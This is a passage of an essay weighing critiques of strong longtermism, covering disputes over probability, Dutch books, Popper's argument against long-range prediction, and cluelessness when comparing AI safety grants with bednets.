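Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the distinction between subjective and objective estimates because GiveWell's figures also contain judgement. A commenter on Chugg's post noted that GiveWell made a fairly arbitrary adjustment for El Niño in its deworming estimates, and that it has to assume results from old trial sites will hold in new places. Chugg agreed that the difference is one of degree, and said that scepticism should grow with the number of assumptions. This rule is sensible but weaker than Masrani's, which forbids comparing subjective estimates with objective ones. If every estimate mixes data with judgement, nobody can sort them into those two groups.

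Chugg also wrote that if one person expects AI safety work to cut existential risk by 5 per cent and another expects 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, nothing can show who is closer. Linch, a Forum user, suggested checking how well each person has predicted other things. Linch accepted that such checks become fairly meaningless for tiny probabilities, certainly at 10⁻¹⁹ and possibly at one in a thousand, but argued that people who are inaccurate about one-in-ten chances deserve suspicion when they give a precise estimate of one in ten billion. Linch added that people can lie even more easily without numbers than with them.

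A track record can therefore discredit a forecaster, but it can't confirm the figure that Shivani's calculation depends on. To check whether events assigned a probability of 3 in 10 billion happen that often, someone would need billions of comparable cases.

### Thornley's £1 billion bet

In the thread on Masrani's essay, Elliott Thornley argued that people have to assign probabilities to the far future, because anyone who doesn't is vulnerable to Dutch books and accuracy domination. He also argued that any probabilities low enough to defeat longtermism look wildly overconfident, so every reasonable assignment favours longtermist interventions.

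A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually, given their credences, but that together guarantee a loss. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.9 that the actor Jon Hamm will enslave us in a white egg-shaped gadget and a credence of 0.9 that he won't. This person will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he does and another 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he doesn't. The tickets cost $1.80 in total and only one will pay out, so the person loses 80 cents whatever happens.

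One set of credences accuracy-dominates another if it is closer to the truth whatever happens. A common way to measure distance from the truth is to square each error and add the squares. Whatever Hamm does, one of the two 0.9s is off by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, so the squares add up to 0.82. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they would add up to 0.5 either way.

To show what overconfidence would look like, Thornley considers the hypothesis that humanity spreads into space and 10²⁴ people exist in the future. Anyone who gives this a probability below one in a billion should be willing to take a bet that loses £1 billion if the hypothesis is true and wins £2 if it is false. Their expected loss is less than £1 and their expected gain is almost exactly £2. Thornley assumes that each pound is worth as much as the last, but a reader may reject the bet simply because losing it would ruin them.

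A one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁴ future people would be enough to restore the original calculation, because 10²⁴ × 10⁻⁹ is 10¹⁵. Thornley says that critics would also have to be almost certain that billions of pounds could not reduce extinction risk by even 0.00001 per cent. With an expected population of 10¹⁵, though, they could be less certain than that. If $1 billion either lowers the risk by exactly that much or does nothing, Shivani's $10,000 saves 1,000 lives or none, so bednets are the better choice for anyone at least 99.8 per cent sure that the grants will do nothing. But for a donor who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of 10²⁴ future people, the grants need only a 3-in-10-billion chance of working to beat bednets.

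Another commenter objected that the grants might backfire, because AI safety work could speed up AI more than it improves safety, or give people a false sense of security. The value of a grant then depends on the chance of success minus the chance of an equally large harm, and a huge population magnifies the result whether it is positive or negative. The commenter also thought that single precise probabilities were arbitrary, since two people with the same evidence could start from different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions. The commenter recommended testing how far a conclusion changes across a range of probabilities.

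A commenter also challenged the premise about Dutch books, pointing out that a Dutch book works only against people who have credences and will bet on them. It shows that their credences should be consistent, but not that everyone must have credences. (The same goes for accuracy domination, since a person without credences has no squared errors to measure.) Thornley had offered another case: given a choice between betting that next year's population will be at least 7 billion and betting that it will be at least 8 billion, everyone should choose 7 billion. The commenter answered that this follows from logic, because anyone who wins the second bet would also have won the first.

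### What counts as a low probability

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised a similar style of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He describes longtermists who offer little new evidence for a strong claim about the future, but say that it deserves at least some small probability and that this is enough when the stakes are enormous.

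Thorstad replies that people can invent such claims without limit. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would be willing to give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because competing claims cannot be true together, most of them must have very low probabilities, and anyone who wants to give one of them a probability of 1 per cent has to argue for it.

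Masrani had used a similar example in 2020, a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 that causes unfathomable suffering. He said that however low his readers set their credence in the war, he could increase the imagined suffering until they would be obliged to devote their lives to "Blueberry-Safety research". He concluded that people should give up this kind of reasoning entirely. Thorstad's approach suggests the less drastic answer of lowering the credence as the story becomes more extravagant.

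It also makes Thornley's limit look less secure. Suppose that a population of 10²⁴ requires five developments, each with a 1 per cent chance given the ones before. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁰, which is below one in a billion, although none of the five judgements seems absurdly confident. Thorstad warns longtermists against making this move many times. A dozen steps at 1 per cent each come to 10⁻²⁴, which would reduce 10²⁴ lives to one expected life. But there may be many routes to a large population, and their probabilities add up.

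The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thought Thorstad was treating his own starting point as the default and leaving everyone else to argue against it. He also thought it far more overconfident to rule out interstellar colonisation within the next 2,000 years. Chappell has a point about the burden of proof, but it applies to Thornley as well. Someone who says "That sounds overconfident" is reporting a starting point, and settling whether it is right takes detailed work on space travel and extinction risk.

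### Masrani's refusal

Thorstad still uses probabilities, but Masrani declines to assign any to beliefs. He traces the demand for them to Cox's theorem, named after the physicist Richard Cox, which derives the laws of probability from assumptions about belief. Masrani takes his statement of it from Mark Colyvan, who lists three:

1. The strength of a belief is a real number.
2. The strength of a person's belief in not-P depends only on the strength of their belief in P.
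3. The strength of their belief in "P and Q" depends only on their belief in Q and their belief in P given Q.

If all three hold, the person's beliefs must behave like probabilities, apart from a possible change of scale. Masrani calls the first the credence assumption and refuses to make it. He quotes Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to the theorem, as saying that this assumption implies that of any two claims, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Some researchers reject this. For example, a person might have no view on whether three heads in a row is more or less plausible than a human settlement around another star by the year 3000.

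Masrani concludes that the so-called laws of rationality are not laws because, unlike physical laws, "they disappear once we stop believing in them". This comparison proves less than he thinks. People can ignore the rules of logic too, and logicians claim only that those who do will make mistakes. He is also wrong that the Dutch book argument rests on Cox's theorem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it from betting behaviour before Cox published his result in 1946. So Masrani still has to show that someone without credences can bet without being exposed to a guaranteed loss.

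A person can decline to assign a probability without exposing themselves to a certain loss. Suppose someone won't put a number on nuclear war before 2100, but will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a war, and up to 60 cents for one worth $1 if there isn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects at most 70 cents and has to pay out $1. However, if the tickets are offered separately at 20 and 70 cents, this person will turn both down and miss the 10 cents they would be certain to make by buying both.

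But a donor can't decline to bet the way this person can, because keeping the money or buying bednets is also a choice. Mauricio, a commenter on Chugg's post, argued that every decision is in effect a bet, and that even going outside is a bet against being hit by a meteor. People with no consistent threshold for accepting bets will sometimes refuse one and then take a worse one on the same event.

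Chugg faced this problem when he said there were good arguments, unrelated to probability, for working on nuclear war. A commenter asked why he would work on it rather than paint a wall blue if he wouldn't even say that the chance of war was above 0.000000000001 per cent. Chugg replied that Andrew Wiles could not have put a probability on proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and that this was no reason not to try. He added that nuclear weapons exist, one country has used them, and others have threatened to.

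Those are good reasons to worry because they make war more likely. A donor deciding whether to spend $1 million on preventing nuclear war or on something else needs some idea of how likely war is. Chugg does make rough judgments of this kind. He thought it "likely" that the future population would exceed 10 billion, but gave that no more weight than ticking a box on a survey. Such rough judgments are enough to rule out painting the wall, but they don't help much when a donor has to compare a small chance of preventing a war with three lives saved by bednets.

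### Deciding by criticism

Masrani's alternative comes from critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, not by raising the probability of beliefs. People freely invent options, then criticise them as hard as they can and ask others to do the same. Masrani compares these two stages to mutation and selection. He says the criticism isn't arbitrary, and his example is the response people would get if they told their family they planned to take up recreational drink-driving. He also follows David Deutsch in thinking that the most important part of a decision is creating new options, which a formula for choosing among existing ones leaves out.

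He thinks even a perfect decision rule would be undesirable. He imagines a superintelligent computer that gives its owner flawless orders every ten seconds through an implant. Nobody could usefully criticise such a machine, and he considers the end of criticism the essence of authoritarianism. But few Bayesians think their credences are flawless, and a donor who writes down "one in 100,000" gives critics a specific number to dispute, as Chugg's own calculation shows.

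Mauricio replied that the method only postpones the question, since critics of a risky plan still need a view about which risks are worth taking. Masrani answered that expected value postpones it too, a reply he develops in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. To choose a breakfast drink by expected value, a person must first decide which drinks to consider, which consequences to include, how likely each consequence is and how to value it. If they make those decisions by expected value too, the regress never ends.

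This shows that people need more than expected value to make decisions, but it doesn't show that they should stop using it once they have their options and estimates. Criticism has its own regress, because someone must decide which objections to pursue and when to stop. Masrani had more or less admitted this in the thread, where he defined creativity as whatever unknown software the brain runs to escape the regress.

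His correspondent also asked what to do when the second-best explanation implies serious danger. Masrani replied that explanations are discrete, and that physicists can't get a better theory by averaging quantum mechanics with general relativity. But people can hedge between theories without averaging them. A doctor who thinks a chest pain is probably indigestion still tests the heart. Masrani could describe the test as criticism of the best explanation, but the doctor chooses it because there is a modest chance of a heart attack and missing one would be terrible.

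### Preparing for the worst case

People who distrust precise credences can still use probability by keeping several probability measures without averaging them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff considered this option in a comment to Masrani, which he reposted on his blog as *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*.

He first argues that uncertainty about a probability is not enough to defeat longtermism. Someone torn equally between a one-in-1,000 chance and no chance can treat the probability as one in 2,000. To defeat longtermism, the probabilities would have to fall sharply as the imagined future grows.

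People who won't average over the possible probabilities can follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. Freitas-Groff warns that such rules can make people avoid information. Suppose an urn holds red and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tosses a fair coin, and a ticket pays $1 for red with heads or yellow with tails. Whatever the mix of balls, the chance of winning is one half, so the ticket is worth 50 cents. But once its owner sees heads, only a red ball wins, and in the worst case there are no red balls, so the ticket is worth nothing. The same reasoning makes it worth nothing after tails. An owner offered 40 cents for the ticket would therefore refuse before seeing the coin but accept afterwards, however it landed. Under the rule, they should pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking.

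Freitas-Groff expects the rule to still favour a longtermism aimed at averting suffering, but that depends on which probability measures a donor includes. Suppose that on the most pessimistic measure, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent and giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers it by one in ten billion. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the donation improves the worst case by 100,000 lives, while giving the money to bednets improves it by three. Chugg would surely insist on adding a measure on which the risk is still 20 per cent but the donation does nothing to lower it. Giving to AI safety would then not improve the worst case at all, and the rule would favour bednets.

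### Later versions of the argument

A later Forum post, also called *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, reaches some of Masrani's practical conclusions without his attack on Bayesian epistemology. The post names Masrani and Chugg among several influences, and it accepts that future people matter and that reducing existential risk is important. It objects that a longtermist project has to achieve very little to look better than the alternatives. With 10²⁴ expected lives, spending the entire GDP of the United States on such a project would do more good than buying bednets if it lowered existential risk by about five parts in a quadrillion.

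The author argues that people who act on calculations like this tend to do worse, even when judged by expected value. Most investors who think they have spotted a bargain would earn more by holding a diversified fund. Likewise, a donor choosing between malaria medicine in Nigeria and a model treaty on space settlement should consider the evidence, each organisation's track record and the chance of useful feedback, without letting one enormous guess about the future outweigh them all. As the author acknowledges, a Bayesian can accept all of this by starting with a strong expectation that speculative projects fail. The objection is therefore more persuasive for effective altruists than Masrani's, since they can act on it without giving up credences.

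Masrani and Chugg still held their position in 2024, when Liron Shapira asked them for their probability of an AI catastrophe in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates. According to the transcript, Chugg said that any number he gave would be a gut hunch that changed from day to day, and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. He was willing to use statistics for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have counts of asteroids and physical models of their paths, but he knew of no good statistical model of geopolitics. Masrani said he refused on principle to put numbers on his beliefs, and he wouldn't even say whether the chance of human extinction within a century was above one in a million.

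Shapira then asked whether humanity was crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani thought it was solid, but agreed that he would not have said so at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. He was happy to say how strongly he believed things, but objected to using numbers because they allow "fallacious comparisons between things that should not be compared". Yet he made a comparison himself when he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. For a donor deciding whether to fund AI safety, that comparison has much the same effect as a probability close to zero.

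## Can the far future be predicted well enough to act on?

Masrani grouped AI doom with the Mayan apocalypse because he thinks Karl Popper proved that nobody can make long-range predictions about humanity, whether they start from a calendar or a computer model. He built the last essay of his series, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (July 2021), around this proof.

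### Popper's argument

Popper summarised the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the course of history, and no science of history can work like theoretical physics. The second premise matters most, and Popper found it convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

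Masrani illustrates this step with a story from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody else can invent it later.

The story shows that people can't forecast an invention's design without inventing it. They can still forecast what inventions will do. The same forecaster could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Many forecasts about AI likewise predict what machines will be able to do and leave open how they will work.

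Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. He thought social scientists could still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

### Tell and Told

Popper proves the second step in another book, *The Open Universe*, where he credits the technique to Alan Turing. Flodorner reconstructed the proof in the comments on Masrani's 2020 essay.

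Imagine two identical machines, Tell and Told, that always predict correctly. They need time to work, and longer answers take longer. At noon, Tell starts predicting what state Told will be in at one o'clock, including any answer Told has printed by then. Told starts on a matching task about a third machine, so Tell and Told begin in the same state. Since they are identical, they go through the same states at the same times.

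If Told has printed nothing by one o'clock, neither has Tell, so Tell's prediction comes too late. If Told has finished by one o'clock, so has Tell. But Tell's answer is longer, because it has to describe Told's answer along with the rest of the machine, so Tell must have taken more time. That contradicts their finishing together, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Popper concludes that a machine can't predict the growth of its own knowledge, because it finishes the prediction only once it has the knowledge.

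Flodorner doubted that this proof has much bearing on longtermism. It concerns exact predictions of a machine's complete state, and doesn't seem to rule out predictions about one aspect of the world, or predictions that give only probabilities. If it did, Flodorner couldn't see how anyone could predict anything, even that the sun will still exist. Nothing in the proof separates short-term predictions from long-term ones. Flodorner did agree that accuracy falls steeply as predictions reach further into the future, and thought some longtermists might underrate this.

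In a shorter exchange in the thread, a commenter said that people can predict future knowledge in terms of probability. Before tossing a coin, for example, they have a 50 per cent chance of knowing a minute later that it landed heads. Masrani answered that this predicts only that they will learn something, just as physicists can expect a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity without being able to say what it contains. The reply was that the odds add information, because people would expect to learn the result whatever the odds of heads were.

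The reply is correct, since the odds on a coin toss are a weak forecast of what people will learn. But the coin is an easy case, because everybody knows the two possible results in advance. People in 1900 couldn't have given the internet a probability, because nobody had thought of it. Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts that require a full list of possible discoveries.

### Climate change and AI

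Max Daniel asked why the argument doesn't also rule out climate policy. The harm from warming by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture, geoengineering and how people adapt. Much of the knowledge involved doesn't exist yet, but nobody concludes from this that governments should do nothing. Daniel thought that if climate planners can manage with conditional predictions, longtermists can too.

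Rob Brekelmans took a position between the two. On climate change, scientists have already measured some warming, and they know where to start gathering data on adaptation or renewable energy. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so there was nothing comparable to measure. He thought that discussing safeguards could still be useful, since humans will develop and deploy these systems, but that expected values were much less useful for AI than for climate policy.

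Daniel replied that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Nobody has observed six degrees of global warming either, and researchers have already seen AI systems fail because of badly specified rewards or biased training data. People can project the cost of computing if the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling about every two years (Moore's law), just as they can project temperatures if emissions continue. He added that a good estimate of warming in 2100 is of little use if a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2050.

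Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws, while longtermist forecasts rest on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which says that warmer air can hold more water vapour. Trends can stop, so a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

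The distinction is real, but climate forecasts depend both on how the planet responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide, which is a matter of physics, and on how much people decide to emit. Masrani quotes figures from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* that put carbon dioxide at about 315 parts per million in 1959 and 390 in 2011. If the average yearly rise continued, the concentration would reach about 518 in 2100. If the rise stopped in 2050, it would stay near 446. The greenhouse effect implies a warmer world in the first case, but we can't use the laws of physics to predict which case will happen.

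Masrani also doubts long-range climate models. In an appendix, he says that predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead often lack the information they need to be meaningful. He cites a 2008 survey in which 94 per cent of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19 per cent thought models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. He still accepts the modest, law-based forecast that more greenhouse gas will mean a warmer planet. Daniel needed only a conditional prediction like this one to make his comparison.

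Masrani then asks what laws longtermists can base their predictions on. For AI, they have nothing like the greenhouse effect. Asteroid detection does rest on the laws of motion, but under the smallest estimate of future population in Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper, it did far less good per dollar than bednets. Longtermists can also make the long-range prediction that humanity will stay extinct if it dies out, which doesn't depend on any trend. But they can't work out from this which grants prevent extinction, or how many people would otherwise have lived.

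Daniel warned that planning only around the predictable parts of the future led to *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two books with a poor record. Masrani replied that both treated trends as laws. The criticism is fair for *The Population Bomb*, which forecast famines in the 1970s on the assumption that population growth would continue unchecked. But *The Limits to Growth* said that people could change existing trends and predicted a collapse only if those trends continued, which is the kind of conditional forecast Popper allowed.

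Popper mainly targeted historicism, the belief that social scientists should discover the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course. As a young man he had been caught in what he called a trap, the idea that if socialism is certain to come, everyone has a duty to help it along, whatever harm that does. Masrani thinks longtermists are in the same trap, and he quotes Toby Ord's line in *The Precipice* that "the rest can wait" until humanity has made itself safe from existential risk. But Ord wants people to work on safety because he thinks they might fail, and they would have no reason to try to lower the risk of extinction if they thought survival was inevitable.

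Masrani has better evidence in a footnote. He quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who sees no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and some lucky hits. This gives donors a reason to distrust detailed stories about the next century, and forecasts of emissions too, though it doesn't prove that ten-year forecasts are impossible.

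Masrani was less cautious in his own judgement about AI, giving "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that the prediction no longer looks nonsensical. But even if it comes true, it will show only that people can sometimes foresee a technology decades ahead, which is weak evidence that they can forecast centuries ahead.

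### Six futures

Masrani took his main example of runaway extrapolation from Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper, in which they replaced the single figure of 10¹⁵ future lives with six scenarios, some including digital minds.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
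| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

He says that multiplying the second column by the third assumes a trend will continue forever, and that doing this six times is "making a mistake six times rather than once".

This objection does not apply to the first row, which assumes that the population stays near its present level, without growing, for a million years. The multiplication is also valid, since the total is always the duration times the average number of lives per century. The choice of numbers does need defending, especially in the lower rows. As with Bostrom's figure of 10⁶⁴, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the last scenario outweighs the whole of the first, here by a factor of 10¹⁹.

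A late commenter on Masrani's first essay made a more useful criticism of the large figures, which the commenter took to reflect how many people a planet or a galaxy could support. The commenter pointed out that nobody thinks humans must reproduce up to the limit even on Earth. Future people will decide how many of them there should be, and their moral views may change unpredictably. The commenter still wanted to prevent extinction, but without using speculative numbers of lives in the calculation.

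### What the bednet figures leave out

Longtermists can reply that the long-run effects of bednets are hard to predict too. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) described a donor whose bednets save a child's life. The child may grow up and have children, which would increase the population. But people also tend to have fewer children when child mortality falls, which could reduce the population. Either way, the effects could continue for thousands of generations, and Greaves thinks they almost certainly matter more in total than the roughly 60 years of life the donor can count on.

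Greaves doesn't know whether those effects are good or bad. A larger population might help or harm economic growth, peace, and humanity's chances of survival. GiveWell has made its analysis of bednets much more detailed. In 2012 it mainly counted deaths averted among children under five, and by 2020 it also covered stillbirths, treatment costs and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. But Greaves says it still contains almost nothing about population size in later generations.

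This is complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. In simple cluelessness, there is no reason to expect one effect over its opposite. For example, helping a stranger across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it could just as easily prevent one. Greaves thinks people can ignore such possibilities.

Masrani describes complex cluelessness as "not being able to see into the future". He asks whether educating a child is a mistake because the child might grow up to be Hitler, and he repeats a friend's joke about saving a starving boy whose distant descendant enslaves us all. Both are cases of simple cluelessness, which Greaves had already set aside. Her example of complex cluelessness instead depends on a known connection between child mortality and fertility.

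Jack Malde, an economist, raised her argument in the comments on *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. He said that complex cluelessness arises when an analysis omits effects that people have good reason to expect and that could turn a good result into a bad one. He therefore thought GiveWell's data had "a massive, gaping hole". He contrasted bednets with teaching philosophy in schools. The lessons might do harm, but he couldn't think of a specific and important way, so he considered his cluelessness about them simple rather than complex. He didn't think this proved longtermism, since saving an animal from a factory farm also seemed to avoid the problem.

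Malde's contrast may exist only because people have studied bednets more closely. A school that adds philosophy has to drop something else, and economists could argue for years about how the change would affect growth and politics.

### Does cluelessness favour longtermism?

Greaves tentatively concluded that cluelessness supports longtermism. In the passage Masrani quotes, she argues that most of the value of bednets comes from distant effects that donors are clueless about, so donors should look for interventions whose distant effects are clearer. She suggests looking at what longtermists typically fund, such as reducing the chance of premature human extinction. Because the future could be so large, even a tiny reduction in that chance would have enormous expected value.

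Masrani calls this circular, since longtermism seems to escape cluelessness only because longtermists are convinced that it does. Greaves's argument is incomplete but not quite circular. She uses longtermists' grants as examples and gives a separate reason for valuing them, the size of the future. That reason works only if the grants make extinction less likely and survival would be good overall. Greaves herself says bednets might also raise or lower the risk of extinction by changing the population.

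Masrani also says that Greaves misunderstands evidence. In his view, randomised trials can only eliminate failed theories. A trial in which a ginger sweet does no better than a placebo refutes the theory that ginger cures headaches. If Tylenol does better than the placebo, the theory that it works has survived another test but hasn't been proved. He thinks evidence was never supposed to show what an act will do in a thousand years, so he isn't alarmed that it doesn't.

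Greaves had also said that nobody can run a trial to find out what bednets will do in a hundred years. But they disagree about what a donor should do next, and a theory of evidence doesn't settle that question.

For an alternative to what he calls "self-induced moral paralysis", Masrani refers readers to Ben Chugg's essay *Moral Cluelessness Is Not an Option*. Chugg summarised his own answer for Malde in the comments on *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, saying that people should admit they can't predict the future, act, criticise the results, and fix the problems that follow. Another commenter added that donors can deal with side effects separately. The cheapest way to save lives is unlikely to also be the cheapest way to cause the harms of population growth, so a donor could probably offset those harms at a cost smaller than the benefit of the lives saved.

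This is useful advice for effects that people can notice and reverse. If bednets put pressure on schools in twenty years, a government can build more schools. But nobody in 2300 will be able to trace a war to bednets handed out in 2020, and nobody will be left to correct a mistake that causes extinction. The donor can fairly say that distant effects with no known direction shouldn't determine the choice. Masrani needed to defend that rule, but his account of trials doesn't defend it.

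MichaelA thought that cluelessness comes in degrees and affects basically every decision. He would drop the term "cluelessness" and ask more familiar questions, such as how easily new evidence would change an estimate and how bad the worst outcomes might be. He thought these considerations mostly counted against longtermism, though he still leaned towards it. A commenter objected that people shouldn't settle on a single best guess, because that guess depends too much on how they happen to weigh the considerations.

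### Cluelessness about longtermist grants

The same commenter applied the argument to longtermism itself, saying that to justify it, people would have to find a specific intervention that no one could reasonably judge harmful in expectation after weighing the evidence. For every longtermist intervention they examined, the commenter had found a plausible way it could backfire. For example, work that slows AI in countries that care about safety could let less careful countries build the most powerful systems first.

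Unawareness makes this harder. A donor may know that there are important possibilities nobody has thought of, and so can't list them or say whether they count for or against the grant. MacIntyre's wheel is one example, and an AI system built on ideas that don't exist yet would be another. A longtermist who assumes that the unknown possibilities cancel out for AI safety has to explain why a supporter of bednets can't assume the same.

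Effective altruists were still arguing about this during a later week of discussion on the Forum, when *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compared worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, they would have almost no beliefs left. This is a good reply to someone who demands proof, but it is less effective against Greaves's example, where the difficulty is that there are reasons on both sides.

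In another Forum discussion, one commenter struggled to justify global health work because the usual analyses leave out foreseeable effects on animals. Another commenter suggested assuming that unknown effects balance out, estimating the known ones within a time limit, and acting on the best overall guess. This advice is workable, but it relies on the kind of invented numbers that Masrani objected to.

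These critics accept much more of longtermism than Masrani does. They care about distant effects as much as near ones, and most are willing to use probabilities, sometimes expressed as ranges. Their doubts therefore apply to bednets as well as to AI safety. Masrani uses the limits of prediction to defend giving to GiveWell's charities, but a donor persuaded by these critics might not know where to give.
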